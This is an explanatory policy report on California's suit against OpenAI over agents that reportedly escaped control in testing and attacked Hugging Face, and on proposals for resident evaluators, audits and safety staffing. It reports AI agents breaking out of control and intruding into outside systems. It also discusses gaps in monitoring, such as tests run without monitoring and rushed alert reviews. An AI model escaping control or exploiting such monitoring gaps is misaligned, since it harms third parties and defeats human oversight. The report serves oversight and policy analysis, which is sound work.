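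The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). Bonta's press release calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but the complaint's figure is for losses of control, only some of which it describes as attacks on outsiders. The alleged targets include foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

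The state is almost as critical of how OpenAI answered its questions. It says the company responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. If that is accurate, neither the regular meetings under the memorandum nor the subpoenas had given the state what it needed. Apple's monitor also had trouble getting documents, but he could take the dispute to a judge who was already supervising the company.

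### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said it had also created a framework for identifying and disclosing further cases (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI added that it had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

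The point about other labs is partly fair, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems without permission, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. A problem common to the industry is a good reason for rules that cover every developer, and OpenAI has asked California's governor for stronger ones, including independent audits. The published reports count in the company's favour because they supplied many of the details its critics now use. The statement that Boone and Smalley quote neither disputes the figure of 80 nor explains what OpenAI withheld from the state or why.

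### What the state wants

Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta is asking for an order forcing OpenAI to change its business practices. He also wants the company to give up profits from those practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and end the alleged public nuisance. Each defendant would pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation.

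The size of the penalties would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. If it counted each person OpenAI misled as a violation, the total could be enormous, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to the complaint. Meta's penalties in New Mexico were large because the jury counted violations this second way. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable assets that Bonta is also supposed to protect.

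Boone, Lecher and Smalley do not mention a monitor in their accounts of what the state wants, but the case could still lead to one. A judge who orders a company to change its practices may also appoint someone to check that it complies, as Judge Cote did with Apple, and the two sides could agree on a monitor if they settle.

California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, but the complaint does draw on the same arrangement. It describes the Foundation as responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the company, in nearly the same words the memorandum uses for the committee. That helps explain why the state sued the Foundation as well as the business, though Rijo notes that the complaint doesn't distinguish between what each did.

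Bonta had practical reasons to use consumer and nuisance law. Those claims carry penalties, which the memorandum lacks, and they focus on what OpenAI did and told the public. Under the memorandum, he would have had to argue about whether directors had considered only the mission or whether the committee had done its job, and there was little public evidence on either question. He could still raise those issues later, because the memorandum reserves his rights.

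If the case leads to a monitor, the state will need to specify what the monitor should measure, since vague standards were a major reason a New Mexico judge refused one for Meta. Based on the Hugging Face incident, a monitor could check what share of test runs the monitoring software covers, how long staff take to notice an escape, and whether they then stop the test. OpenAI's records should contain most of this information, but the memorandum doesn't give anyone outside the company a general right to inspect them.

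## Proposals for resident evaluators and required safety staff at AI developers

California's lawsuit could eventually put a monitor inside OpenAI, but only after the company's agents had attacked another business. Several proposals from 2026 would have outside experts work inside or oversee all frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) without waiting for a court to find wrongdoing. Congress had passed none of them by early December. Europe and China already have some rules on safety staff, though some are much more specific than others.

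### Three bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act would station government staff inside AI companies. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the toughest of three competing bills.

The evaluators would test a model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, and require a certain level of human oversight. Even these powers might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. The evaluators would have needed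 to watch how OpenAI ran its tests as well as check the results.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that states could pass stronger laws. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

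The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on private reviewers instead. Under its July text, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own published safety plan. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. This organization judges whether the safety plan is good enough, covers models that only the company's staff use, and reports at least every six months.

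Some of these terms deal with problems that weakened earlier reviews. The verification organisation must send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't get the final version softened first. It must also describe any material limit on its access. It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it found the weakness and the developer ignored its advice. That gives it a reason to be accurate, as bonuses and rechecks did for pollution auditors in the Gujarat trial. But the developer still picks the organisation, so lenient verifiers may win business.

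The weakest part of the bill is its standard for risk controls, which are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, since one may think a disaster is ten times as likely as the other does. A New Mexico judge refused to appoint a monitor for Meta partly because the state had left this kind of question open. The Commerce Department would have to settle much of the bill's standard in regulations.

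The July bill requires the yearly auditor to assess how the company has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for its safety plan, but it doesn't set a number of safety staff or a budget. The assessment is sensible because few orders require anyone to examine how much authority safety officers have.

If a developer breaks the rules on safety plans, audits or incident reports, the US attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation per day, along with an injunction (a court order to comply). State attorneys general who sign up to receive incident reports can also sue. An injunction could lead to a monitor, since a judge may want someone to check that the company is obeying it.

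Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a broader discussion draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

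The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It also uses private verification organisations. In September, Schiff had called placing "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising ideas, and wanted a law requiring it at all AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

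| | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | MONITOR Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Government evaluators inside the company | Private auditors and licensed verification organisations | Private verification organisations | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes | Through a court injunction, for the breaches described above | Yes, by refusing approval | No |
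| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced | Law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce their bills again in the next one.

### What Anthropic and the White House have proposed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in 2026 for resident evaluators, experts who would work inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Companies rarely ask for such oversight. Apple fought its monitor, and Meta argued in court that a monitor would slow down safety work.

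The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was more modest. Politico obtained a copy in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the most serious kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

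Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible, then said it would revise the draft.

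The White House has got quicker results with a less demanding, voluntary accord, which six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed in September. In early December they agreed to deadlines for it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

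The companies will therefore have auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies and the government haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are meant to monitor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company could meet the December deadline by designating some existing employees as a team and signing a contract with an accounting firm. The accord may still be useful if it gets auditors into companies that have never had one, but the published deadlines do little to distinguish a serious effort from nominal compliance.

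### New York's AI office

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that penalised Deloitte, PwC and Promontory over their work for banks.

Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The office, which the developers fund through fees, can make rules, assess the developers and publish a yearly report. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

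The funding is better designed than in most of the earlier cases, because the companies pay the regulator but can't choose who examines them. The choice of regulator is also promising, because the department has long experience of examining complicated companies that don't want to be examined. But its staff know about banks, so it will have to recruit people who understand AI models. The law doesn't station anyone inside a company or let the office veto a release.

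### Staffing duties in Europe and China

The European Union comes closest to requiring safety staff at frontier developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

Under the safety chapter's commitment on responsibility and resources, a company that signs the code must say who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level, from the board down. It must give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. At least one executive must support and monitor this work, and that executive can't also run research or product development. This separation would have been useful at Volkswagen, where the head of engine development could overrule engineers who objected to the cheating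 software.

"Appropriate" leaves the first judgement about staff numbers to the company, much as "adequate resources" did in the American bank orders, but Wells Fargo needed the OCC's non-objection to its staffing assessment. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore challenge a clearly inadequate team, but it would first have to decide what counts as adequate.

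China has set staffing ratios for content reviewers, though not for people who test AI models. In November 2020 its broadcasting regulator told live-streaming platforms to employ at least one front-line reviewer for every 50 live rooms. Platforms must register the reviewers they have trained and report the number of rooms, hosts and reviewers every quarter. An industry association had earlier told short-video platforms to have, in principle, one reviewer for every thousand new videos a day.

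These ratios have an advantage over a fixed number because the staff must grow with the work. An inspector can also check them easily. But a reviewer watching 50 rooms at once can give each room little more than a second per minute, so a company can meet the ratio even if its reviewers miss a lot. Much of the reviewers' job is also political censorship, and a government may accept a different kind of accuracy from censors than from staff meant to prevent accidents.

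Chinese standards for generative AI are vaguer and call for providers to have enough monitoring staff to match the scale of the service. No American or European law appears to set a minimum number of safety staff for an AI developer.

### Residents in nuclear plants and banks

American nuclear plants have the best-known resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two at each plant, which has to give them office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. The commission pays their salaries and recovers most of its costs from the industry through fees, so an inspector doesn't depend on the plant for work. The US government also chose ZTE's coordinators, but ZTE paid for them directly.

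A resident can become too sympathetic to the people they work beside, a problem economists call capture. The commission guards against this mainly by rotating inspectors, who can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Inspectors also can't own shares in the companies they inspect.

Rotation and access don't guarantee that residents notice the worst problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the corrosion developed. Even when residents report a problem, their head office can fail to act on it. The commission had considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. Its inspector general found that concern about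 the owner's finances had influenced that decision.

Banks are a closer comparison, because much of what matters in a bank is in its records and software. The OCC stations examiners full-time at the largest American banks and normally replaces the lead examiner at each bank every five years. Federal law also makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the agency before taking a job with a bank they recently examined.

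The OCC had examiners inside Wells Fargo throughout the fake accounts scandal. In January 2010, more than three years before the Los Angeles Times exposed the problem in late 2013, they learned of about 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were gaming the sales targets. The OCC's own review in 2017 found no sign that the examiners had properly investigated the cause of the complaints. The examiners had the access they needed, but no rule required them to follow up such a warning with a specific test, such as calling a sample of customers to ask whether they had opened their accounts.

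This suggests a law on resident evaluators should say what they must do with a warning and how quickly the head office must respond. It could also require two evaluators with overlapping terms, so that one always knows the company well and the other is new enough to find its habits strange.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

The government has few people who could do this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's testing centre as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. More funding and higher pay would help, though AI companies could still outbid the government for the best people.

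A shortage of staff can weaken a strict law or make a reasonable one harmful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework under which the centre would have to test each model before release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the safeguard would depend on the centre having enough staff. Without a deadline, an understaffed centre could hold up every new model in the country. The paper also notes that with only about five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private firms could. Even 100 good evaluators would provide about 20 for each developer.

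Private evaluators are also scarce, and strict independence rules shrink the pool further because most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, taken its money or belonged to a group that campaigns on AI risk. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that is very concerned about the dangers of AI. The European code lets a company go without an outside evaluator if it searches early and can't find a qualified one.

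The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies still test their own models or choose the firms that do. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies and rechecked some of their work, the system would share most features of the successful trial in Gujarat.

### Trade secrets, speed and disappearing safety teams

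An evaluator with full access would see highly valuable secrets, including training methods and the models themselves. Stationing the evaluator at the company reduces the risk of a leak, because the material never has to leave the building. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and require them to read documents on the premises. These limits are reasonable for a description of a training method, but an auditor who can't take notes on a long series of test results will struggle to justify a finding later.

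Rotation makes the problem worse. An evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Google could carry many secrets that Google would want, while a nuclear inspector who moves to another plant carries few that its owner would want. Lawmakers may have to accept longer terms than they would like and compensate by having a second team recheck the evaluators' work.

If a review ends in a yearly report, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the report comes out. The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring verification reports at least every six months and a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months. But OpenAI's agents went from crashing a server to attacking Hugging Face within two weeks, so only someone already on site, or an automatic alert to someone outside the company, could have been quick enough.

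Developers can also weaken a safety team without abolishing it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI moved the remaining members to its other research groups. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

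OpenAI could reassign its safety staff or cut their computing budget and still employ as many people with safety in their job titles as before. A staffing mandate could guard against this by requiring the company to tell the regulator before making either change. A resident evaluator would notice a reassignment sooner, because the people who used to answer the evaluator's questions would be working on something else.

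### Developers' objections

Developers most often object that detailed rules will soon be out of date. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislature to remove a new state agency and penalties for breaches that had not yet caused harm from an earlier safety bill, which the governor later vetoed. It argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write detailed rules in advance. The objection has some merit, because a test designed for one generation of models may be useless for the next. But it applies more strongly to writing tests into a statute than to having evaluators, who can change their tests as the models change.

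Meta gave a different reason for refusing to sign the European code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Terms such as "appropriate" resources do leave a company unsure whether it has complied. The best reply is to write more precise duties, which would also be easier to enforce. In August 2026 Meta accepted a detailed list of duties and an auditor in its settlement with the states.

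A further objection is that government evaluators could serve whoever is in power. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. An administration could use evaluators to favour one developer over another or to punish a company for its politics. This is a serious problem for the SAFE AI Act, which would give the same department a veto over releases. Supporters can reasonably reply that private evaluators also have a conflict of interest when the developer pays them. Published standards, a right of appeal to a court and evaluators whom the president can't easily dismiss would reduce the danger but not remove it.

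Evaluators also take up engineers' time, though nobody has measured how much a resident evaluator would slow a frontier developer down. In the comparison by Gallo and colleagues, companies with monitors innovated less afterwards, but the reason was unclear.

### How an order can disappear

A developer may only have to wait for a friendlier government to escape an order it dislikes. Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing service with a feature for generating customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature could produce detailed reviews unrelated to the user's real experience, and that some subscribers had generated thousands. In December 2024 the agency completed a consent order banning Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews.

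On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr after about a year. It concluded that the original complaint had not shown a legal violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the agency, had voted against the case in 2024. He is now a vice chair of the White House task force that negotiated the December deadlines with AI developers, according to Stan.

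The FTC reversed its order against Rytr because it decided it should not have brought the case. It did not say that Rytr had reformed. There was a respectable argument for the reversal, because the agency had not shown that anyone had posted the fake reviews, and people can misuse almost any writing tool. But the reversal also shows how easily new commissioners can undo an agency's order, and X Corp. is now asking for similar relief.

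Other arrangements are harder to undo. Meta's settlement with the states is a court judgment, so a new attorney general can't cancel it alone. A federal statute requiring resident evaluators would stay in force under a new president, though a hostile administration could leave the jobs unfilled. The White House accord is the easiest to undo, since the companies can just stop complying.

### A hypothetical example: 50 staff or 24 hours

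In a hypothetical example, a developer's monitoring software flags 12,000 suspicious actions by its AI agents each week, and a person needs ten minutes to review each alert. Reviewing them all takes 2,000 hours, a week's work for 50 people at 40 hours each. A regulator could order the company to hire 50 safety staff or to review every alert within 24 hours. At first, the two orders seem to require the same thing.

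| What happens | "Hire 50 safety staff" | "Review every alert within 24 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 work Monday to Friday | Met | Broken, because Saturday's alerts wait until Monday |
| Alerts rise to 18,000 a week | Met, with 6,000 alerts a week left unread | Needs about 75 people, or a faster method |
| The company moves 25 of the 50 to product work but keeps their titles | Met on paper | Broken, with about 6,000 alerts a week left unread |
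| Reviewers spend one minute on each alert | Met | Met, with much less scrutiny |
| The company resets the software to flag only 6,000 actions | Met | Met with 25 people |

The 24-hour rule is better in the first three situations because it measures the work and lets the company find a cheaper way to do it. A fixed number can still be useful when a company has almost no safety staff, but a ratio would be better, in this case one reviewer for every 240 alerts a week. Nurse ratios work in a similar way, but nobody yet knows how long a person needs to understand what an AI agent was trying to do.

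Neither rule covers the last two situations. To prevent rushed reviews, the order would have to define what counts as a review, for example by requiring a written reason for closing each alert. To prevent the company from resetting the software, the order would also have to require the regulator's consent before any change to what the software flags.

An outside assessor can check the 24-hour rule by picking 300 alerts at random from the company's records and finding out whether someone reviewed each one in time. If all 300 pass, the assessor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. If 1 percent of all alerts had been late, the chance of finding no late ones in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. At ten minutes each, rereading all 300 alerts would take 50 hours, a little over one person's working week.

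One percent of 12,000 is still 120 alerts a week. If the company missed only one alert, and that alert was the start of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a sample of 300 would probably not include it. The assessor would need a clean sample of about 3,000 to lower the limit to 0.1 percent. It makes more sense to check every alert in the most dangerous categories and a random sample of the rest.

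The assessor also can't tell from the sample whether the reviewers reached the right conclusions without judging each case again. The sample covers only the period it was drawn from, and it is reliable only if the company's timestamps are genuine, which Boeing's inspection stamps were not.

Most importantly, the sample contains only actions that the software flagged. OpenAI's monitoring software wasn't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could have reviewed every alert perfectly and still missed the attack entirely. To find such a gap, an evaluator has to go into the company's systems, list every place where agents are running, and have a test agent misbehave in each one to see whether an alert appears.
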